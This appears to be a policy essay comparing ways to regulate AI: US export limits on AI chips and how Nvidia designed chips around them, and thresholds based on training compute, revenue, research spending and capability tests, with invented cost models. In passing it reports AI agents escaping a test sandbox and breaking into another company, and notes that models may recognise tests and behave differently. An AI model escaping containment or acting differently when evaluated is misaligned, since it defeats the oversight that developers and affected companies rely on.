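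Safeguards can also weaken just as the danger grows. If an insurer gives a bank its own bonds as collateral, the bonds will lose most of their value when the insurer fails, so bank capital rules don't count them. A sandbox has a similar weakness, because a model that is better at hacking is more likely to escape and can do more damage if it does.

The third difference is who holds the protection. When an insurer posts collateral, it hands cash or bonds to the bank that would suffer the loss. OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to protect companies like Hugging Face, but OpenAI designed, controlled and paid for them. Hugging Face couldn't inspect them or ask for more. A developer that pays for safeguards while others bear much of the risk will probably spend too little on them, unless a regulator or a court makes it pay for the damage.

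SB 53 comes closest to measuring exposure in the summary of risks from internal use that large developers send confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers submit the summary, along with incident reports, through Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary could mention how many agents a company runs and what they can access, but the law doesn't require that information, and the company does the assessment itself.

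Large developers also choose the risk thresholds in their own safety frameworks. METR notes in a guide to AI rules that these commitments are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A cautious company could therefore be fined for missing a strict target that a careless company never set. Banks that estimated their own risks had a similar incentive to underestimate them. The November review would have the state set the minimum standard and independent testers check that companies meet it.

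## US export limits on AI chips

A company that wants to run thousands of agents needs chips, and chips are easier to count than agents. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required companies to get a licence before they sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It wants to keep the chips out of weapons design, military planning and surveillance. (The Bureau has the same initials, BIS, as the Bank for International Settlements, but no connection with it.)

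Chips have published specifications, so the Bureau could write its limits in numbers. It has since changed what it measures several times, twice after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed a product that complied with the rules.

### Performance and link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first limit was on performance, which the Bureau now calls total processing performance, or TPP:

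TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach it with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 989 trillion 16-bit ones, so it scores about 15,800 either way. The EU's count of training compute is not adjusted for precision.

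The Bureau set the second limit, on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, at 600 gigabytes a second. This speed matters because developers split a large training run across thousands of chips, which have to keep sending each other their results.

Both numbers seem to come from an older Nvidia chip, the A100. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

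### The H800

Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit, but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could sell the H800 in China without a licence.

A slower link slows training, though engineers can recover part of the lost time. Suppose each chip in a training run calculates for 20 milliseconds and then exchanges 9 gigabytes with other chips. The exchange takes 10 milliseconds on an H100 and 22.5 on an H800, so each step takes 42.5 milliseconds instead of 30, and the run takes 42% longer. If engineers halve the data sent, the H800's step takes 31.25 milliseconds, 4% longer than the H100's step with the full 9 gigabytes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

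### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) stopped considering link speed and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which ended sales of the H800. It also defined TPP precisely, because companies had complained that the old figure could be calculated in several ways.

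A performance limit alone would have left another gap. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that a buyer could have matched one restricted chip by buying several smaller ones. The Bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only the parts that a manufacturer makes with an advanced process count towards the area.) The 2023 limits for data-centre chips were:

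| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller notifies the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller notifies the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| Anything lower | | No licence under this rule |

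Suppose a company split the H100's design into four chips. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so each smaller chip would have an area of about 203 square millimetres and a TPP of about 3,960. That is under 4,800, but each chip would still need a licence because its density would be 19.4, the same as the H100's. If an older design needed the full 814 square millimetres to reach a TPP of 3,960, its density would be 4.9, and its seller would only have to notify the Bureau. A buyer limited to such chips would pay for much more silicon, and probably more electricity, to get the same performance.

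The rule is less strict for personal computer chips. A chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centres needs a licence only if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and even then the seller can use the notification route. Two chips with the same performance can therefore face different rules if only one is designed or marketed for data centres.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 line. It has the same area as the H100, so its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 line. If the chip had been 2% faster, Nvidia would have had to notify the Bureau before selling it. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) says Nvidia explicitly designed the H20 to comply with the earlier limits.

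The table compares it with the H100, the H800 and the H200, a later chip on the same design.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,400 | 15,800 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Link speed, gigabytes a second | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read data from its own memory. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's performance, but its memory bandwidth is 19% higher, and neither version of the rule limited memory bandwidth.

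For running a model, memory bandwidth can matter more than performance. To write each token, a chip has to read all the parameters that the model uses for it. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, so that every token requires 70 gigabytes of reading. With one user at a time, the most the chips can write is:

- H100: 3,350 / 70 = about 48 tokens a second
- H20: 4,000 / 70 = about 57 tokens a second

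The arithmetic adds little to the time per token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 140 billion operations, which the H100 can do in 0.07 milliseconds, while reading the parameters takes it 21 milliseconds. The H20 needs 0.47 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 17.5 for the reading.

This changes as the chip serves more people. It can read the parameters once and use them to generate the next token for every user in a group, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with the group. The figures below are the most tokens per second each chip could generate across all users at its top 8-bit speed.

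| Users at the same time | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 10 | 480 | 570 |
| 100 | 4,800 | 2,100 |
| 300 | 14,100 | 2,100 |

The H20 stays ahead up to about 44 users, after which the H100's extra performance puts it in front. The calculation leaves out the memory that each conversation needs. A chip has to read that memory separately for every user, so including it would help the H20. Neither chip could hold 300 long conversations alongside a model this size.

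Training resembles the bottom of the table because a developer can process large batches of text at once. TPP is therefore a fairly good guide to a chip's value for training, but a poor guide to its value for answering a few users quickly. This weakness mattered more once reasoning models began to write thousands of tokens before answering. According to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025), Chinese companies had at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, but in early 2025 they were reportedly ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

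### Peak and achieved speed

TPP measures what a chip could do if all its arithmetic units worked at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies to base it on the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. In the single-user example, the H100's arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time and the H20's about 3%, but TPP doesn't account for this.

President Biden's 2023 executive order had the same problem with clusters of chips. Besides setting a reporting threshold for models, it required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second. The order didn't specify a number format, so a cluster would reach the threshold with about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed or about 50,500 at their 8-bit speed.

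A cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days if it ran at its theoretical maximum. It would need 29 days at 40% of the maximum, and 58 days if something such as slow links held it to 20%. The reported theoretical maximum would be the same in all three cases.

The line would also have treated clusters with very different memory bandwidth alike. About 338,000 H20s or 50,500 H100s can perform 10^20 8-bit operations a second, but the H20 cluster has eight times the memory bandwidth. If each chip ran the 70-gigabyte model for one user, the H20 cluster could generate about 19 million tokens a second and the H100 cluster about 2.4 million.

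A peak figure is tolerable for a reporting duty, because it is an upper bound on how much arithmetic the hardware can do and a company can calculate it before switching anything on. Under an export rule, though, the seller can design a chip that has a low peak figure but runs the buyer's task quickly.

### A licence for the H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) said in its securities filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed, or a combination of the two. The government had finally limited memory bandwidth, but it did so through a notice to one company and used that company's own chip as the threshold.

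The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rules already restricted sales for that purpose. They defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 million billion 32-bit ones, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that accused Tencent, a Chinese internet company, of training a large model at a site equipped with H20s, and said that the site probably broke this restriction. If that is right, buyers were assembling restricted systems from unrestricted chips, which the Bureau's limits on single chips could not prevent.

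The ban didn't last. Fortune (2025) reported that in late July, as part of a trade truce, the administration signalled it might allow H20 sales after all.

### The 2026 limit on memory bandwidth

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X chip to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The Bureau now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It still presumes it will refuse applications for chips that reach either limit.

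This was the first published limit on memory bandwidth, and it came in a rule that loosened the controls. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The new performance threshold is 1% above that chip's TPP, so this time the Bureau seems to have set the threshold to fit the chip.

The size of this concession depends on the measure. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20, which is roughly the ratio of their TPPs. Serving one user at a time with the 70-gigabyte model, the H200 could generate about 69 tokens a second, 20% more than the H20's 57. For training, the H200's advantage is much closer to sixfold.

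The rule also limits the quantity of each chip model that a company can export to China. The exported chips' total TPP can't exceed half the total for chips of that model the company has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could send up to 200,000 to China, with a combined TPP of about 3.2 billion. That is about twice the cluster threshold in Biden's order, if the threshold is counted in 16-bit operations. Earlier performance limits on sales to China applied to each chip separately and didn't cap the number sold.

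An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. Sellers must also show that the sales won't delay American orders, and must report which customers in China and certain other countries will use the chips remotely.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them, for example by renting time on chips in Malaysia and sending its data over the internet. The 2023 rule covered part of this problem by requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-owned data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to restate that requirement in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. But a company from another country could still own the data centre and rent it to Chinese customers.

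A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with that case. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The Bureau's threshold is therefore strict compared with the training thresholds, though a developer could stay under it by renting from several unconnected operators. Linked data centres that share work count as one, much as a swap dealer and its affiliates do.

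The November rule comes closer to measuring deployable capability than the limits on single chips did, because it counts the total compute available to a group of users for training or running models. It still counts peak speed and leaves out memory bandwidth. It also applies only to chips on the control list. The H20's TPP and density are too low for that list, so H20s may not count towards the 12 million.

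The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

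### What the revisions cost and achieved

Nvidia bore the clearest cost. In April 2025 it warned that the H20 requirement could cost it $5.5 billion, and in May Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue. It had designed the chip to fit the government's published limits, and the government then added a measure that those limits didn't include.

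Other companies faced uncertainty about the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration said in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally remove most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster says companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied. The 2022 rule had already drawn complaints that only a few specialists could understand it and that cautious firms would refuse lawful business. The Bureau disagreed that only a few specialists could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations.

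Revising the limits also gave buyers time to order chips before stricter rules took effect. The Bureau had refused to delay the 2022 rule because Chinese companies would have used the extra time to stockpile equipment. Yet they could buy H800s until late 2023, and Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in the weeks before the April 2025 requirement. heise online attributed some of the earlier H20 orders to buyers who expected a ban.

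Each change stopped sales of the chip that had prompted it, at least for a while. But the Bureau kept chips with the H100's performance out of China's legal market for only about 26 months, from November 2023, when the 2023 rule took effect, to January 2026, when the H200 became eligible for a licence. Making the H200 eligible was a political decision that a better measure of performance wouldn't have prevented.

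Anyone can calculate TPP and density from a chip's specification before it leaves the factory, and a laboratory can check them on the chip itself. By contrast, a regulator who asks for a model's training compute usually has to take the developer's word. TPP also corrects for precision with a simple multiplication, and density makes it harder to replace one good chip with several small ones. These were reasonable measures if the aim was to slow the training of large models.

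They were much worse for limiting how well China could run models. A limit on memory bandwidth in 2023 could have caught the H20 before Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth, though Nvidia would probably have designed a different chip. The form of the test also matters. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia had to get below only one of them. If reaching either limit had been enough, Nvidia would have had to get below both, and the H800 would have been much weaker. Bank rules work this way, since a bank has to satisfy the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted requirement separately.

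Such a rule would also cover chips that do little for AI, like a processor with fast links but modest performance. One member of Congress passed on a company's worry that broad limits would shut out basic American products and leave the market to foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. The Bureau said it was also concerned about putting American companies at a disadvantage.

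## Proposals to replace or supplement the training-compute line

The Bureau could replace one measure of chips with another within a year or two because chip makers publish the speed, size and memory bandwidth of their products. Regulators who want to identify risky AI developers have fewer figures to work with, and experts have argued since 2024 about whether training compute is good enough for this.

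### The 2024 dispute

In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published a paper arguing that training compute predicts risk poorly. Hooker thought the relationship was uncertain and changing fast, so any threshold written into law would soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds were for. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They thought it was good enough for deciding which developers a regulator should look at, but that most legal duties on AI shouldn't depend on it.

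The best argument from defenders of the training-compute line was that a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and a new model has no users to count. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument because OpenAI hadn't yet released one of the models involved, so a rule that waited for a model to attract users would have applied too late.

Other parts of Heim and Koessler's case have held up less well. They considered compute hard to game because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a weaker model, and they saw better algorithms as gradual progress, not a way around the rules. But if Jared Kaplan of Anthropic is right that a developer could stay at the frontier without a training run above 10^26 operations, it could avoid the American thresholds without weakening its models.

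They also wanted regulators to count only pretraining, because in nearly all the cases they knew of, fine-tuning had used no more than about 14% as many operations as pretraining. That advice is harder to defend now that DeepSeek has used about a fifth of R1's compute for training after pretraining, and OpenAI's o3 has far outscored GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss.

Hooker's criticism looks stronger than it did in 2024, when Transformer wrote that the best language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though it may have used at least nine times as many operations. But these models come from two of the richest developers in the world, and Heim and Koessler mainly wanted compute to separate such developers from the thousands of firms that train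 small models. The comparison doesn't show that compute fails to do that.

Lawyers have also taken up Hooker's worry. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that legal definitions based on operations may not last, because new designs make training more efficient. It lists other ways to tell models apart, including test scores, revenue, uses, and the number of users or parameters.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took a middle position, in which compute would serve only to screen for developers that deserve attention. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised officials to decide what a rule is for before choosing its threshold. It also called for a way to replace the measure as well as the number. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced a measure in this way when it dropped link speed in 2023. The EU can amend its threshold without a new law, but so far it has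 kept both the number and the measure.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) advised the same experts to combine a compute threshold with tiers of duties, exemptions and capability tests. It proposed judging any definition by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, and how clear and flexible it is. The proposals below do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

### Anthropic's line for large developers

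In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these conditions at least once a year. Anthropic also suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

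The compute threshold is one-tenth of California's, which helps cover efficient developers, and the financial tests exclude small firms. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, also adds a revenue threshold to its definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Revenue and research spending are easier to check than training compute, because companies already have auditors. A company also has a fair idea of both before it starts a training run. But a large firm can dispute how much of its revenue comes from AI, or describe research as ordinary product work. Anthropic's definition doesn't mention affiliates, so a company might try splitting its training and its sales between two subsidiaries. SB 53 and the swap dealer rule both count affiliates together.

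David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has been the proposal's most prominent critic. After Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in October, Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the line would raise costs for small developers that rich ones could absorb. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the proposed line at about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

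Four days later Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used fewer than 10^26 operations. So 10^25 may be a hundredth of the compute one leading company uses and more than a tenth of what another uses. If Congress raised the line to 10^26 to spare smaller firms, it would also exempt most of the Claude models.

Anthropic's main reply is that the money tests already protect small firms. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that the rules "should apply only" to developers that pass those tests. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, which plenty of start-ups could afford. But a start-up that trained such a model, earned $50 million and spent $300 million on research would fall outside Anthropic's definition. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a plain 10^25 line than against the June proposal.

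The concern that the rules would eventually cover start-ups is harder to answer. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation, but AI companies grow much faster than prices do. A start-up that spends $100 million a year on research and triples its spending annually would pass $1 billion in a little over two years, perhaps before it had many customers. If the duties cost $20 million a year, they would then take 2% of its research budget, compared with 0.2% for a company spending $10 billion. But a company that can spend $1 billion a year on research may well be able to build a model as dangerous as Anthropic's.

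Amodei also answered the wider charge that established companies want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his view that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation this way, while people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. He considers both positions too simple. His answer leaves open whether Anthropic would gain, since a rule can reduce risk and still help the company that proposed it, as the argument over OpenAI's requests to California showed.

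Other critics thought the draft bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it fell well short of a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned the June proposal into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for.

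A lower threshold wouldn't fix a weakness in the June proposal's definition of a critical safety incident, which closely follows SB 53's. The definition drops the requirement that somebody be hurt when a thief takes a model's weights, but keeps it when a developer loses control of a model. A developer that met every size test could therefore still argue that it didn't have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

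### Research spending as the trigger

Some proposals drop the operation count altogether. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan recommended regulating companies instead of individual models, and selecting those companies by something like annual spending on AI research. Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes a similar approach. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it would apply to any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

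A spending test covers much of the development work that a training-compute threshold leaves out. If a company spends $900 million on experiments and synthetic data, then trains a very strong model for $60 million, a compute threshold depends mainly on the $60 million run, while a spending test depends on all $960 million. The company can't reduce that total by distilling a large model into a small one, because it still has to pay for the large one.

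A government could check the figures through auditors or the tax authorities, although they wouldn't be final until after the end of the year. A company could evade the test by moving research into a joint venture, or by getting chips from a cloud company in return for shares. Spending is also a poor guide to what the research is for. A carmaker might spend $2 billion a year on driving software that couldn't write a computer virus. This is a good reason to combine the test with another one, as Anthropic does.

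Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns instead that if five or ten more states each choose their own definition, developers will have to follow a dozen sets of rules. It would prefer that states keep to one definition of the frontier, in line with national and international standards.

### A line that moves with the largest model

Hooker also wanted thresholds that moved with the field. In one version, a rule applies to every model trained with at least a tenth as many operations as the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that about 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this test until 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan for that number of models, whereas Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the fixed 10^25 line was 165 models by the end of 2028.

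A developer can't work out a line set at a tenth of the largest model's training compute without knowing how many operations that model took, which its rival probably keeps secret. If Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra is right, the line is 9.4 × 10^25. If the true figure is 4 × 10^26, the line is 4 × 10^25. A developer planning a run of 6 × 10^25 would have to comply only in the second case. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish only the line, but it would have to verify the largest total especially carefully.

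A developer's status could also change after it started training, if a rival finished a larger model. A company could exploit this to evade the rule by carrying out one enormous run with outdated methods, which would raise the line above its other models. At Clark's prices, 10^27 operations would cost about $1 billion, so nobody is likely to do it just for this purpose, but a company planning a huge run anyway would get the exemption at no extra cost.

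A relative line suits a regulator that wants early warning from the largest models, but it works badly when the leading developers differ in efficiency. With the line at 9.4 × 10^25, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would probably have fallen below it because OpenAI had used so much more compute.

### Tests of dangerous capability

A capability test is meant to measure danger directly. Evaluators check whether a model can, for example, break into a well-defended computer system or help a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026) compares this with aircraft testing and proposes letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Amodei says Anthropic had previously supported only disclosure rules because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them.

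Test results come late because evaluators need a model to test, and by the time they finish, the developer may have been using it internally for weeks. Testing can also be dangerous, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside companies, which would let them examine a model earlier than a pre-release check does.

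Developers could also influence the result. A tester who gives the model poor tools or only a few attempts will underestimate the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic's June proposal also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that evaluators be paid from a common fund so that they don't depend on the company they are judging. Banks had the same conflict of interest when they modelled their own risks.

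The institutions for this are only partly in place. California recently passed laws to create independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, and its governor wants state agencies to speed both up. OpenAI published its proposal for federal rules in June, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who would carry out the assessments.

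Transformer objects that without some kind of threshold, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that obviously don't pose the risks being tested for. A cheap automatic test could reduce this burden, but it is also easier to train a model to fail a cheap test on purpose.

### Counting first, testing second

Two-stage rules use the training-compute count only to select models for testing, and restrict only those with bad results. Heim and Koessler recommend this approach, as does Transformer. Swap regulation already works in a similar way, using the $8 billion line to select dealers and then applying more detailed measures.

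Anthropic's proposal is also a two-stage rule. A developer selected by the operation count and the money tests must hire an independent evaluator. The agency could take action against the developer if the assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". This test is much closer to credit exposure than a raw capability score is, because effective safeguards lower the measured risk.

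The second stage can't help with a model that never reaches it. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting several alternative criteria for the first stage. Some versions of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, also applied to models that matched the abilities of those above the compute line. The publication Transformer called that clause a bit of a fudge but thought it worth having. The EU can similarly designate models below its line, and a limit on pretraining loss could be another criterion.

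A rule's reach depends on whether developers must meet all of its conditions or just one. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that meet both its compute and size conditions, so a developer that keeps its compute below 10^25 operations is exempt, however rich it is. Nvidia used the same kind of gap when it designed the H800. Covering developers that meet either condition would close the gap but would also bring in carmakers and small start-ups. One compromise is to apply inexpensive duties, such as reporting, to developers that meet either condition, and expensive duties only to those that meet both.

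### Five invented developers

The following companies are invented, and the last column is something a real regulator wouldn't know.

| Company | Operations used in training | AI revenue | AI research spending | Serious danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient laboratory | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes, its model hacks like an expert |
| Wasteful laboratory | 4 × 10^26 | $200 million | $1.5 billion | No, its model is weaker than free ones |
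| Start-up | 10^24, added to an open model that took 2 × 10^26 | $5 million | $10 million | No, its model drafts insurance letters |
| Biology company | 3 × 10^23, on gene sequences | $20 million | $60 million | Yes, its model could help design a virus |
| Agent company | None, since it buys access to a model | $2 billion | $50 million | Yes, it runs 20,000 copies inside hospital computer systems |

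The next table applies each rule to these companies. "Yes" means the company has duties under the rule. It is a mistake if a harmless company has duties or a dangerous one has none. The relative line is based on an assumed 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train the largest model.

| Rule | Efficient lab | Wasteful lab | Start-up | Biology company | Agent company | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
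| EU: 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 3 |
| California: 10^26 | No | Yes, the lighter duties | No | No | No | 4 |
| Biden's order: 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Anthropic: 10^25 and large | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 3 |
| Michigan bill: research spending | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 3 |
| A tenth of the largest model | No | Yes | No | No | No | 4 |
| Capability test for every new model | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 1 |
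| 10^25, then a test | Yes | Tested, then released | No | No | No | 2 |

California's threshold and the relative line do worst, because each selects only the wasteful laboratory. The EU might later release that laboratory from its duties if the laboratory could show that its model was far behind the best. Adding Biden's lower line for biology to the two-stage rule would reduce that rule's mistakes to one.

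The start-up falls outside Anthropic's money tests and Michigan's spending test however its operations are counted, and its model would pass a capability test because it is harmless. But the EU's and California's rules exclude the start-up only because they don't count the operations behind the open model towards its total. If those rules counted every operation behind a model, the start-up's total would include the 2 × 10^26 operations that somebody else used, and it would have the same duties as the wasteful laboratory.

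No rule in the table applies to the agent company. Even a perfect capability test would examine only the model, but the danger here comes from 20,000 copies with access to hospital systems. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users, but that would put duties on the model's developer, which may not know what its customer has connected the model to. A regulator would need a separate rule for companies that run AI systems, based on the number of copies and what they can access.

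The table also weights all mistakes equally, although unnecessary paperwork for the wasteful laboratory would do much less damage than an unsupervised model that helps somebody make a virus.

### The cost of each mistake

A simple formula puts the two kinds of mistake into the same units:

Cost of a rule = (harmless firms included × cost of compliance) + harm expected from dangerous firms missed

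Sacks's objection is about the first part of the formula, and Hooker's is mostly about the second. To see how they interact, suppose, with invented numbers, that a low line of 10^25 operations applies to 100 firms, six of them dangerous, and misses a seventh dangerous firm. A high line of 10^26 applies to ten firms, four of them dangerous, and misses the other three. Light duties, such as reporting and basic tests, cost a firm $0.5 million a year. Heavy duties, such as outside audits and strict security, cost $20 million a year. Each dangerous firm has a 1% chance a year of causing $10 billion of damage, so its expected harm is $100 million a year.

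- Low line with light duties: 94 × $0.5 million + 1 × $100 million = $147 million
- High line with heavy duties: 6 × $20 million + 3 × $100 million = $420 million

The low line is much better. It would be better even if the missed firms did no harm, because light duties for 94 harmless firms cost $47 million and heavy duties for six cost $120 million. If light duties cost $5 million per firm, the low line would cost $570 million, and the high line would be better unless the expected harm from each dangerous firm was above $175 million.

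This overstates the benefit of light duties, because the formula assumes that a dangerous firm becomes safe as soon as the rule applies to it. Suppose instead that light duties prevent half of the expected harm and heavy duties prevent 90%. The two-stage rule in the last row gives light duties to all 100 firms and heavy duties to those that a test flags. The test flags five of the six dangerous firms and four harmless ones. Figures are in millions of dollars a year.

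| Rule | Compliance by harmless firms | Harm from firms missed | Harm the duties don't prevent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low line, light duties | 47 | 100 | 300 | 447 |
| Low line, heavy duties | 1,880 | 100 | 60 | 2,040 |
| High line, light duties | 3 | 300 | 200 | 503 |
| High line, heavy duties | 120 | 300 | 40 | 460 |
| Low line, then heavy duties after a bad test | 127 | 100 | 100 | 327 |

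The low line with light duties now beats the high line with heavy duties by only $13 million, and it would lose if light duties prevented less than about 48% of the harm. The result therefore depends largely on whether reporting and basic tests change what developers do. The break-in is a reason to doubt that they do, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test the company had chosen to run.

The two-stage rule is the cheapest here because only nine firms face heavy duties. It would lose that advantage if the test wrongly flagged ten harmless firms instead of four, because the total would rise to $447 million, the same as for light duties alone. Evaluators who want to look strict could easily make that many mistakes among 94 firms.

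A low line with heavy duties is the worst choice, and it is what Sacks fears. California's November recommendations include baseline standards and independent testing for all AI companies, so their cost will depend heavily on what the state requires of small firms.

Nobody has real values for most of these numbers. The hardest to find is the number of dangerous firms below the line, because those firms don't report anything. An AI regulator could collect data like the CFTC's on small swap dealers by requiring a short annual report from every developer above a lower line, such as 10^24 operations, and testing a random sample of their models.
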